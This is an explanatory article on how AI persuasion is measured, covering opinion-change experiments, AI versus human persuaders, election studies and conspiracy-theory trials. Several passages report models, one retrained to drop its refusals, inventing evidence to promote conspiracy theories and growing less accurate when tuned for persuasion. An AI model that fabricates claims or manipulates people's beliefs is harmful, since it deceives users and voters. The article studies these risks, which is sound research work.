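# How to evaluate AI persuasion beyond measured opinion change

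## How AI persuasion is usually measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, decide or do. In current research the persuader is nearly always a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to reply to what users type. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots each week, some of them about politics, and that political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Researchers usually use a single number to describe how much such a conversation can persuade someone.

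That number includes any change of mind that a conversation causes, by whatever route. Everyday moral language distinguishes between rational persuasion, manipulation and deception. Rational persuasion is influence through relevant facts and sound reasons that the listener can examine and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines the listener's capacity to reason, though where exactly it begins is contested. Deception is leading someone into a false belief, whether with false statements or with true ones arranged misleadingly. Three people collecting for the same charity might each get £10 from you, one by showing you audited figures on what a donation buys, another by making you feel that you would be a monster to walk away, and the third by inventing the figures.

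### The standard experiment

Researchers usually test a persuasive message by measuring people's attitudes before and after they read it, though the details vary between studies. Asking readers how good they think the message is would be easier, but according to *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, a message can get better ratings without changing anyone's attitude.

1. The participant reads a statement, typically a policy proposal, and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three such ratings.
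2. A computer assigns the participant at random either to a persuader or to a comparison group.
3. The participant has a text conversation. In the persuasion group, the other party is a model with instructions to argue for the statement. The comparison group usually chats with an AI too, about something unrelated.
4. The participant rates the same statement again.
5. The researchers compare the average second rating in the two groups.

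The last step gives the persuasion effect, which is the average difference in stated opinion between people who met the persuader and people in the comparison group. *How do AI models persuade?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, defines it the same way.

The comparison group has an unrelated chat because people's answers can change even without a relevant argument. Someone who answers the same question twice within fifteen minutes may answer slightly differently the second time, and a pleasant conversation on any topic might make them more agreeable. These effects occur in both groups, so they cancel out when the groups are compared. In one experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure, a model tried to persuade the comparison group that cats are better than dogs.

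Researchers assign participants to groups at random because people who are curious or easily swayed might otherwise be more likely to choose the persuader. The groups then differ only by chance before the conversation, so the persuader caused any clear difference afterwards.

Suppose a thousand people rate the statement "The voting age should be 16". Five hundred then talk with a model that argues for it, and their average rating rises from 46 to 57. The other five hundred chat about gardening, and their average rises from 46 to 48.

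**Persuasion effect = 57 − 48 = 9 points**

The first group rose by 11 points, but the gardeners, who heard no argument, rose by 2, so only 9 points are attributed to the AI. In practice the two groups' starting averages never match exactly, so researchers correct for the difference with a statistical model that accounts for each person's first rating.

Repeating the study with another thousand people would have given a slightly different estimate, perhaps 8 or 10 points. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, such as 6.5 to 11.5 points. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

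The 9 points are an average. They could mean that every participant in the first group ended up 9 points higher than they otherwise would have, or that 150 of the 500 ended up 30 points higher and the other 350 were unaffected.

### What the model brings to the conversation

A persuasion effect depends on the model, its training and its instructions. The instructions come in a system prompt, a text given to the model before the conversation and hidden from the participant. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) includes its system prompts in full. For the Canadian election, the prompt told the model to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based" and to make the participant lean more towards a given candidate. It also gave the model the participant's rating of the candidates, their stated likelihood of voting and the issue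 they cared about most.

Further training can raise the score. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of effective persuasion. With a reward model, a second model predicts how persuasive each possible reply would be, and the system picks the one predicted to be most persuasive. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that such training made models up to 50% more persuasive.

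A model's measured persuasiveness depends on its prompt, so a result should specify which prompt was used. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports the largest set of experiments so far, in which 76,977 participants talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by about 8.3 points, while those told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved it by almost 11, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Combining every technique that helped had an estimated effect of 16 points on average and 26 among people who had disagreed at the outset, according to Vargiu and Nai.

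### How large the effects are

A change in points on an opinion scale is hard to interpret without a comparison. In a project of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, Hackenburg and colleagues compared six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

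The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament the team had run beforehand with 1,154 entrants, competitive debaters, and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later made a second attempt after coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The 19 canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

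| Persuader | Persuasion effect (95% interval) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

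The two figures in each row add up to the AI effect in that comparison, about 13 or 14 points. The average over the first two experiments is 13.9. Coaching may have helped the debaters a little, but the interval for their improvement, −0.5 to 2.5 points, includes zero. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. The models' advantage appears to come from how much information they can fit into a conversation.

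The same team also measured small donations of real money, in addition to stated opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the comparison group, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Elections are a harder test because many voters made up their minds long ago. Lin and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 presidential election in the United States (2,306 participants) and the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530) and Poland (2,118). Participants named the issue (or, for some of the Americans, the personal quality) that mattered most to them, explained why, and then exchanged messages with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that in the American experiment,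 about two months before the vote, three rounds of conversation with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Donald Trump. Both shifts are small compared with 13.9, but Waldron notes that the shift among Trump voters was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the two previous presidential elections.

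News accounts give a figure of about 10 points for Canada and Poland, which comes from a comparison with no neutral group. Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked with a model supporting one candidate with people who had talked with a model supporting the other. The gap between the two groups was 10.0 points in Canada (95% interval 7.5 to 12.6), 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2) and 2.9 in the United States (2.0 to 3.7). This gap adds together shifts in opposite directions. Relative to where people had started, each model moved them about 5 points in Canada and Poland. The Canadian 10 and the British 13.9 are therefore not directly comparable, and ranking persuaders by their published scores requires checking what baseline each score uses.

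These shifts changed how some respondents said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said that about one in ten respondents switched in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, according to the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. He added that people may not vote the way they say they intend to.

Accounts differ on what the participants expected. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, states that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the study's supplement, the researchers told participants in the American experiment that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, then explained the model's instructions in the debriefing. The difference matters when applying the results to real campaigns, because people who expect to be persuaded may listen differently from people who expect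 a neutral chat.

The size of the effect also depends on when the second rating takes place. Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the immediate change remained, or a quarter if everyone who failed to return had fully reverted to their old view. Hackenburg and colleagues waited five to ten months, by which time the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human effect was too small to detect, as was any effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. A score taken minutes after a conversation is best read as an upper limit on the lasting effect, at least when there has been only one conversation.

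### What the persuasion effect leaves open

Besides collecting ratings, both teams checked the persuaders' facts with an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade text. A judge can grade far more text than a human panel could, but its grades need to be interpreted with some care. In the American election experiment, the judge scored statements for accuracy from 0 to 100. It gave 25 to a claim that Harris supported Medicare for All, because she had since moved away from that policy. It gave 75 to a passage on Trump's promises to protect Social Security and Medicare, which it rated accurate but marked down for omitting his earlier openness to cuts. A single grade therefore combines whether the persuader's statements were true with how fairly it chose what to include, and an evaluator might want to measure the two separately.

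The persuasion effect alone doesn't show why people's opinions shifted. A 9-point shift could come from a strong piece of evidence, flattery, trust in a machine that seems to know everything, or fatigue from reading a very long message.

The score also does not measure whether people moved towards the truth. In Canada, the model arguing for Mark Carney shifted people 4.6 points in his favour, and the model arguing for Pierre Poilievre shifted people 5.2 points in his. There may be no correct answer about who deserved to win, but the same experiment on a question that does have one could just as easily produce substantial scores for both the model arguing for the right answer and the model arguing for the wrong one.

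The measured change may also depend on whether participants heard other views. Each of those Canadians talked with one advocate, instructed to favour one candidate. Rand warns, in Waldron's report, that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A participant who moves 10 points after hearing half the case might keep or lose all of that change after hearing the rest, but the second rating is taken too early to show which.

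## Why equal changes of opinion can have different causes

The case for measuring more than the persuasion effect rests on a short argument:

1. A persuasion effect is an average difference in ratings between two groups.
2. Different processes can produce the same average difference.
3. So someone who knows only the average cannot tell which process produced it.

The first line repeats the definition. The third follows from the other two. Similarly, knowing that two numbers add up to 12 does not tell you what they are. Any dispute would have to be about the second line.

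Suppose a town opened a bypass two years ago. Three residents rate the statement "The bypass has made our roads safer" at 50 out of 100. Each then talks with a different chatbot and afterward rates the statement at 62.

The first chatbot goes through the whole record. Injuries on the old roads have fallen from 40 a year to 22, but crashes on the bypass now injure another 9 people a year, and two years is not long to judge by. The second chatbot mentions only the fall from 40 to 22. The third cites a nonexistent university study in which the bypass reduced injuries by 70%.

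All three residents add the same 12 points to the average. They also all moved in the right direction, since 31 injuries a year is fewer than 40. Checking whether they now lean towards the truth would therefore not distinguish them either. They differ in the mechanism of influence, the process by which a message changed someone's mind.

An invented example shows only that this could happen. If real persuaders typically gained 12 points with good evidence and 2 points with fabrications, a high score would still be decent evidence of good arguments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) give a reason to hope for such a gap, since true claims tend to have more and better evidence behind them and people can often tell a strong argument from a weak one. But they also note that a claim only has to look like a fact to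 be convincing, and that a persuader who is free to invent can choose whatever would convince most. Their experiments test which of these views is right.

### The same model arguing both ways

In Study 1, American adults named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, explained why they half believed it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued in the study. Committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways, so comparing how easily each group changes its mind would have confused the effects of the arguments with differences between the people.

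A computer then randomly assigned each of the 1,092 participants to a model that argued for their theory or one that argued against it. Both were the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence whichever side it argued. A typical conversation lasted about five minutes.

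Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1) when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1) when the model debunked it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the rise was mostly a move away from the truth. If the model were more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones, debunking would have had the larger effect. Its effect was 1.5 points smaller, a difference that could easily be chance.

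These figures measure change from each person's first rating because the experiment had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues left it out because similar earlier experiments had found almost no change in such groups. If belief falls by about a point without any persuasion, the true promotion effect is slightly larger than 13.6 and the true debunking effect slightly smaller than 12.1. That adjustment would not support a truth advantage.

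Study 2 repeated the experiment on 814 people with the ordinary GPT-4o, safeguards in place. The safeguards made little difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. It raised belief by 11.9 points when promoting a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when debunking one. These changes were almost the same size, but the fact-check rated 22.8% of the model's supporting claims false when it was promoting a theory and 4.5% when it was debunking one.

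These results don't establish that the false claims did the persuading. Most of the promoting model's claims were not false, and the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points. When told in Study 3 to use only accurate claims, the model still raised belief, though by much less. A referee for *Nature* made a similar point about an early draft of the election experiments, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, under the heading "Unclear Mechanisms". The referee objected that observing a persuasive model use a certain strategy shows only a correlation between the two. A transcript records what a person read, but some of it may have had no effect.

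Participants' own ratings don't settle the matter either. In Study 1, they rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), and said the promoting model gave them more new information and felt more collaborative. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting model may have felt more collaborative because people had picked theories they half believed, so the debunking model had to contradict them while the promoting model agreed with them. The promoting model's better ratings may not hold for every model. When the researchers pooled all four of their studies and kept only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the debunking models were rated better. The paper's discussion does not reconcile the two results.

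The averages also don't show how far individual people moved. Debunking shifted 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion shifted only 7% that far. Promotion produced many small increases in belief, as if people had concluded that there might be something in the theory, while debunking led a smaller number to mostly give it up. This difference, which appeared again in Study 4, may be the best evidence in these experiments that truth helps a persuader somewhat.

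### Four models with the same instructions

Study 4 tested four leading models, with their normal safeguards, on 1,272 new participants. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Claims rated false | Change in belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
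| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) |

Claude and Grok had similar effects on opinion, although the share of false claims was about twice as high for Grok. Gemini had the largest share of false claims and the smallest effect of the three models that mostly complied. Three models are too few to show how fabrication and persuasiveness are related in general, but no one could have inferred these models' shares of false claims from their effects on opinion.

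GPT-5.2 scored −14.0, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. The score therefore doesn't show that the model is bad at promoting conspiracy theories or that its arguments for this one backfired. A model that can't promote a conspiracy theory might score as low as one that won't, but testers need to respond to the two differently, because a change in training or a cleverly worded request might make the unwilling model a capable promoter.

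Participants in this study also wrote a mock social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Across the four models, debunking cut the proportion of people who would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the proportion who would share a post against it by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect. Claude and Grok increased the proportion who would share a supportive post by 8.8 and 8.5 percentage points, just short of statistical significance, and Gemini had no clear effect. So promotion moved people's private ratings about as much as debunking did, but it changed what they were willing to share publicly much less.

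Costello and colleagues think people are cautious about spreading claims that might turn out to be false, because doing so can damage their reputation. Another possibility is that the new ratings in the promotion group reflected little real change in belief.

### Whether a changed rating is a changed belief

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. This alone could produce the main result of Study 1, because participants who wanted to help the researchers would move their answers up when the AI argued up, and down by about the same amount when it argued down.

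The direct evidence on whether respondents just give the answers they think researchers expect is fairly reassuring. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a randomly chosen group what the researchers expected to happen. On average, this did not change the results. Even offering some respondents money to answer as expected had no consistent effect. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that the problem is usually small and that good design can normally deal with it.

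It is less clear that this carries over to chatbots. Mummolo and Peterson expected small effects partly because people filling in an online survey have few clues about what the researchers expect. They see one version of the material, mixed in with other questions, and never meet a researcher whose manner might reveal the hypothesis. Someone who has just spent five minutes with a chatbot arguing that the moon landing was staged knows which view the chatbot was arguing for, and may feel a bit rude giving the same answer as before. However, the respondents who were told the hypothesis outright also knew what the researchers wanted, and it made no difference to their answers.

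Costello and colleagues argue that if participants were just being obliging, they should have offered to share posts supporting the theory as readily as they raised their ratings, and they didn't. This is some evidence, though perhaps weaker than it seems, because telling a researcher that you would post about chemtrails is more embarrassing than moving a slider. Participants might have raised their ratings out of politeness but still been unwilling to say they would post.

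Some participants may not have had a belief to change. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, found that even people who call themselves 100% certain of a falsehood often answer differently when asked again later. He thinks those with middling or low certainty are close to guessing blindly. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments started between 25 and 75. The conversations did have an effect, since random guessing cannot explain why one group went up and the other went down, and the screening questions did make people give reasons for their mixed feelings. But a move from 50 to 63 might be better described as acquiring a slight lean than as changing one's mind, and it would be risky to assume that the same model could move a convinced sceptic by 13 points.

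Measured opinion change also depends on which question participants are asked. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk with a model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. After each conversation, participants rated how strongly they held to their initial arguments and, separately, how much the conversation had altered their views. People who began highly convinced mostly stayed that way, yet many participants reported a moderate or fairly large change of view. An evaluator who asked only the first question would conclude that the AI had little influence, but asking only the second would lead to the opposite conclusion. Neither set of ratings was compared with ratings from people who had no such conversation, so the study can't show which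 conclusion is more accurate.

A lasting change in opinion is better evidence that people were persuaded. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) was the forerunner of the conspiracy experiments. GPT-4 Turbo tried to talk 2,190 believers out of a conspiracy theory they held. In the first of the study's two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a comparison group and had not recovered two months later. Participants also became somewhat less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered. Politeness towards the chatbot is unlikely to explain either result.

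Costello and colleagues infer from this durability that people had thought the arguments through, since psychologists generally find that changes of mind based on careful thought last longer than those based on emotion or the speaker's standing. Inferring how people changed their minds from durability is more reasonable than inferring it from the average change alone, but it is still not conclusive. They acknowledge that each conversation mixed rational argument with social cues, which makes the process hard to confirm, and they left open whether an AI could be as effective at persuading people of falsehoods.

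Real behaviour is harder to fake than a rating, and the fundraising experiment with Save the Children showed that AI can influence real donations, but behaviour does not simply follow ratings. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which models asked people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Conversations raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that most improved people's opinion of the petition were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, where 1 would be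 a perfect match and 0 no relation.

Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of those eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The correlations deserve some caution because they rest on 15 and 8 data points, and in the second experiment all the strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Opinion ratings therefore seem to measure a real change, but not how ready someone is to act.

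### If only the outcome matters

Even if equal changes of opinion have different causes, the difference may seem unimportant when people end up with sensible beliefs and make good decisions. Someone who gets vaccinated because of a slightly misleading leaflet has the same immunity as someone who does so after reading the trial data.

A party that wants to know how many votes a chatbot would win it tomorrow needs little more than the average effect on votes. But a rating taken a few minutes after a conversation is only the first of many outcomes, and knowing how the opinion changed helps predict the later ones. Suppose a neighbour tells the three residents about the injuries on the bypass. The first resident has already taken them into account and stays at 62. The second has not, and drops back. The third stays at 62 until somebody looks for the university study.

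The conspiracy experiments included an actual version of this test. For ethical reasons, everyone who talked with a model promoting a conspiracy theory then read a notice that it might have used false information. They also had a second conversation, in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o went through the first one and rebutted each false claim. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below that level. One participant in Study 2 began at 49 on the theory that the government sprays chemtrails to control people's behaviour, rose to 99 after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and fell to 10 after the correction.

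Study 4 also gave the correction to the debunking group. The two groups had moved about equally far, but the same kind of fact-check reversed the change only in the group that had been persuaded to believe the theory. This would be expected if the promoted beliefs had depended on claims that failed fact-checking. It isn't a clean test, though, because the correcting model also argued against the theory, and participants who had just read that an AI misled them had an obvious cue to lower their rating. They also gave the third rating immediately after the correction, so it is unknown whether the old belief later returned.

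Process also matters for predicting what a persuader will do with other claims, but the evaluator has to look at more than one conversation. GPT-4o's accuracy as a debunker came largely from the side it was told to argue. Over 95% of its claims passed the fact-check when it was debunking, but its share of false claims was five times as high when it was instructed to argue the opposite side. An evaluator who had examined only the debunking conversations might have concluded that the model persuades people with the truth. To learn whether a model's persuasiveness depends on the truth, an evaluator has to make it argue for something false, as in Study 4, where this test separated GPT-5.2 from the other three models.

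Opinion change also depends on whether listeners can learn how reliable the AI is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people tricky questions about science, logic and probability, each with a correct answer, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and was always wrong with others. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned whom to believe, and followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

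Students in a trial run had answered these questions correctly only 47% of the time, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the AI against. Even so, people who were successfully weighing the arguments should have done better than this. They appear to have trusted the source, and someone who accepts a correct answer on trust will probably accept the next wrong one too.

An evaluator can measure further outcomes, such as what happens to opinions after a correction, when the claims are false, or a month later, without examining how the model persuaded people. Several of the most useful tests work this way. But nobody can test a model on every claim it will ever argue for, or against every rival who might later answer it. To predict the untested cases, an evaluator needs some idea of why the tested ones came out as they did.

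## Experiments that identify what moved people

To find out which parts of a conversation changed people's opinions, researchers can vary one part and keep the rest the same. They might randomly assign participants to a chatbot that quotes statistics or to the same chatbot instructed not to. If opinions change less in the second group, the cause could be the missing statistics or something else that the instruction removed along with them.

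That last possibility is hard to rule out because researchers can't add or remove statistics directly. They change the model's instructions, and a model told to leave out statistics will use something else instead, such as anecdotes.

### Eight persuasion strategies

The three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* applied this method to 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. For each conversation with a persuader, a computer randomly gave the model one of eight instructions:

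- Information: offer plenty of facts and evidence.
- Storytelling: share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- Norms: show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones.
- Moral reframing: connect the position to the listener's own moral values.
- Deep canvassing: draw out the listener's views at length before arguing.
- Debate: use rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament.
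- Mega: choose freely among all of the above.
- Basic: simply be as persuasive as possible.

The information prompt was 2.3 points (27%) more persuasive than the basic one, compared with 1.4 points for the next-best prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were less persuasive than giving the model no strategy, although both come from research on how humans persuade each other.

Personalisation made little difference, though many people had worried about it. Telling the model about the participant's views, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added 0.4 points on average. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different later training were 3.5 points apart.

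Random assignment shows that the prompts affected persuasion, but it doesn't show that facts did, because the information prompt may also have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim from about 91,000 conversations, which produced 466,769 claims. The newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

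The researchers then looked at every condition they had varied, including the model, its training and the use of personal data. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variability in persuasion effects, and for 75% among models with their developers' own training. These percentages describe why some versions of the AI persuaded more than others, not why a particular person changed their mind. The researchers also didn't assign the number of claims at random, and a reply with 25 claims probably sounds more expert too.

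The advantage of the information prompt may not hold for every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same prompt to four models that argued with Americans about immigration or the minimum wage. Averaged over the models, the information prompt was no more persuasive than a plain request to persuade. Claude, Gemini and Grok did slightly better with it, but GPT-4.1 did much worse. GPT-4.1 raised the share of people on its side by 17.1 percentage points with the plain prompt, but by only 12.7 with the information prompt. The study covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the larger study, but the result is a good reason to check what a model did with its instructions before attributing its persuasiveness to the strategy they describe.

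### Persuasion rose while accuracy fell

*Levers* also measured claim accuracy, the share of a persuader's factual claims that a fact-check rates as true. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate. But the information prompt, which made models most persuasive, also made the strongest persuaders less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claim accuracy was 78% under the other prompts and 62% under the information prompt. GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

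Training had similar effects. Choosing each reply with a reward model made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 percentage points less accurate. Supervised fine-tuning raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but had no clear effect on persuasion. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

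The main results can't show whether the models persuaded people by making things up, because the number of claims and the share of false ones rose together. The same pattern would appear if the number of claims persuaded people and the falsehoods contributed nothing. A model that has to produce 25 factual claims in nine minutes might run out of accurate ones and start inventing others.

In a further test of whether inaccuracy itself persuades people, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* treats this as some evidence that inaccuracy was a by-product rather than a cause of persuasion. The evidence is rather weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate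 claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which could hardly have had a visible effect on opinion either way.

In a more informative comparison across all the conditions, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. False claims were therefore not more persuasive than true ones, but these results give no evidence that they were less persuasive.

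### Taking the facts away

Removing facts from a conversation tests whether the persuader needed them, not just whether adding them helps. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which features mattered in the debunking conversation that had reduced belief in conspiracy theories in their 2024 experiments. The 1,290 participants in the first study began with an average belief of 82 out of 100 in a theory they had each named. Some had the standard conversation with GPT-4, and others had a version with one feature changed.

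| Version | What changed | Fall in belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Just the Facts | The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | Replies were about half as long | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Adversarial | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Overt | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
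| No Facts | The AI could not use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

Only the No Facts version was clearly weaker than the baseline. Among people who had leaned towards their theory, 16.5% leaned against it after the baseline conversation, compared with 5.7% after the No Facts one. Two changes to how the researchers measured belief also made no detectable difference.

The comparisons in the other rows could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is more than half of the baseline effect. They are good evidence that a debunker can have a large effect without writing a long reply or seeming neutral, but they don't show that these features contribute nothing.

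The No Facts instructions also ruled out counterarguments and reasoning, and the model almost never cited sources. Instead, it told stories, drew analogies and appealed to sympathy. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. A person who doubts the official account of 9/11 might feel lectured by this, so some of the 7-point gap could be due to what replaced the evidence. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that "facts" here stands for a bundle of features.

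Facts seem to persuade less when presented without the reasoning. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. Some talked with a debunking model, and others read a list of the facts then known. The conversation reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment.

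Hardly anything was known about the man who shot at Trump, and in that case the model relied less on evidence than when it debunked older theories. It more often urged caution until more was known, or asked what would count as support for the theory. These are still appeals to reason, but a count of factual claims would largely miss them.

### Shorter replies and single messages

If the number of claims matters, replies with fewer claims should persuade less. In the contest between AI and champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models write at a human pace, sending about 55 words per message after a delay of a minute and a half. Normally the models wrote 294 words in under a second. The constraint cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the persuasion effect by 4.2 points. The constrained models did no better than the coached debaters.

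Participants also rated the constrained models' arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Both ratings fell by about 12 points, while enjoyment and the feeling of being understood fell by only 6 or 7. This suggests that the models lost their advantage mainly because they conveyed less information, although the constraint changed length, speed and content at once.

In *Just the Facts*, however, the debunking model was no less effective when its replies were shorter. The two results may be compatible. The concise debunker still made about 18 claims per conversation, down from 26, which is a much smaller cut. It was also answering reasons the participant had just written down, so a few well-chosen rebuttals might have been enough. Someone arguing for a policy has to guess which argument will appeal to a stranger, and making more arguments improves the chance that one will.

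Studies also differ on how much more persuasive a conversation is than a single message. In the *Levers* experiments, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, with 903 believers, a single message tailored to the person's theory had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (58% to 101%).

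In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried to change the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on how schools should handle political topics. They found no clear difference between formats. One generic message from GPT-4 did about as well as six turns of direct argument. They also had a model summarise the core argument each participant had received, and the summaries were much the same across formats. In the *Levers* experiments, however, a seven-turn conversation had room for many more claims than a 200-word message, so the apparent advantage of dialogue there may partly come from the extra material.

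### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Researchers can also keep the chatbot the same and vary what the listener knows. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that used the information prompt. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in.

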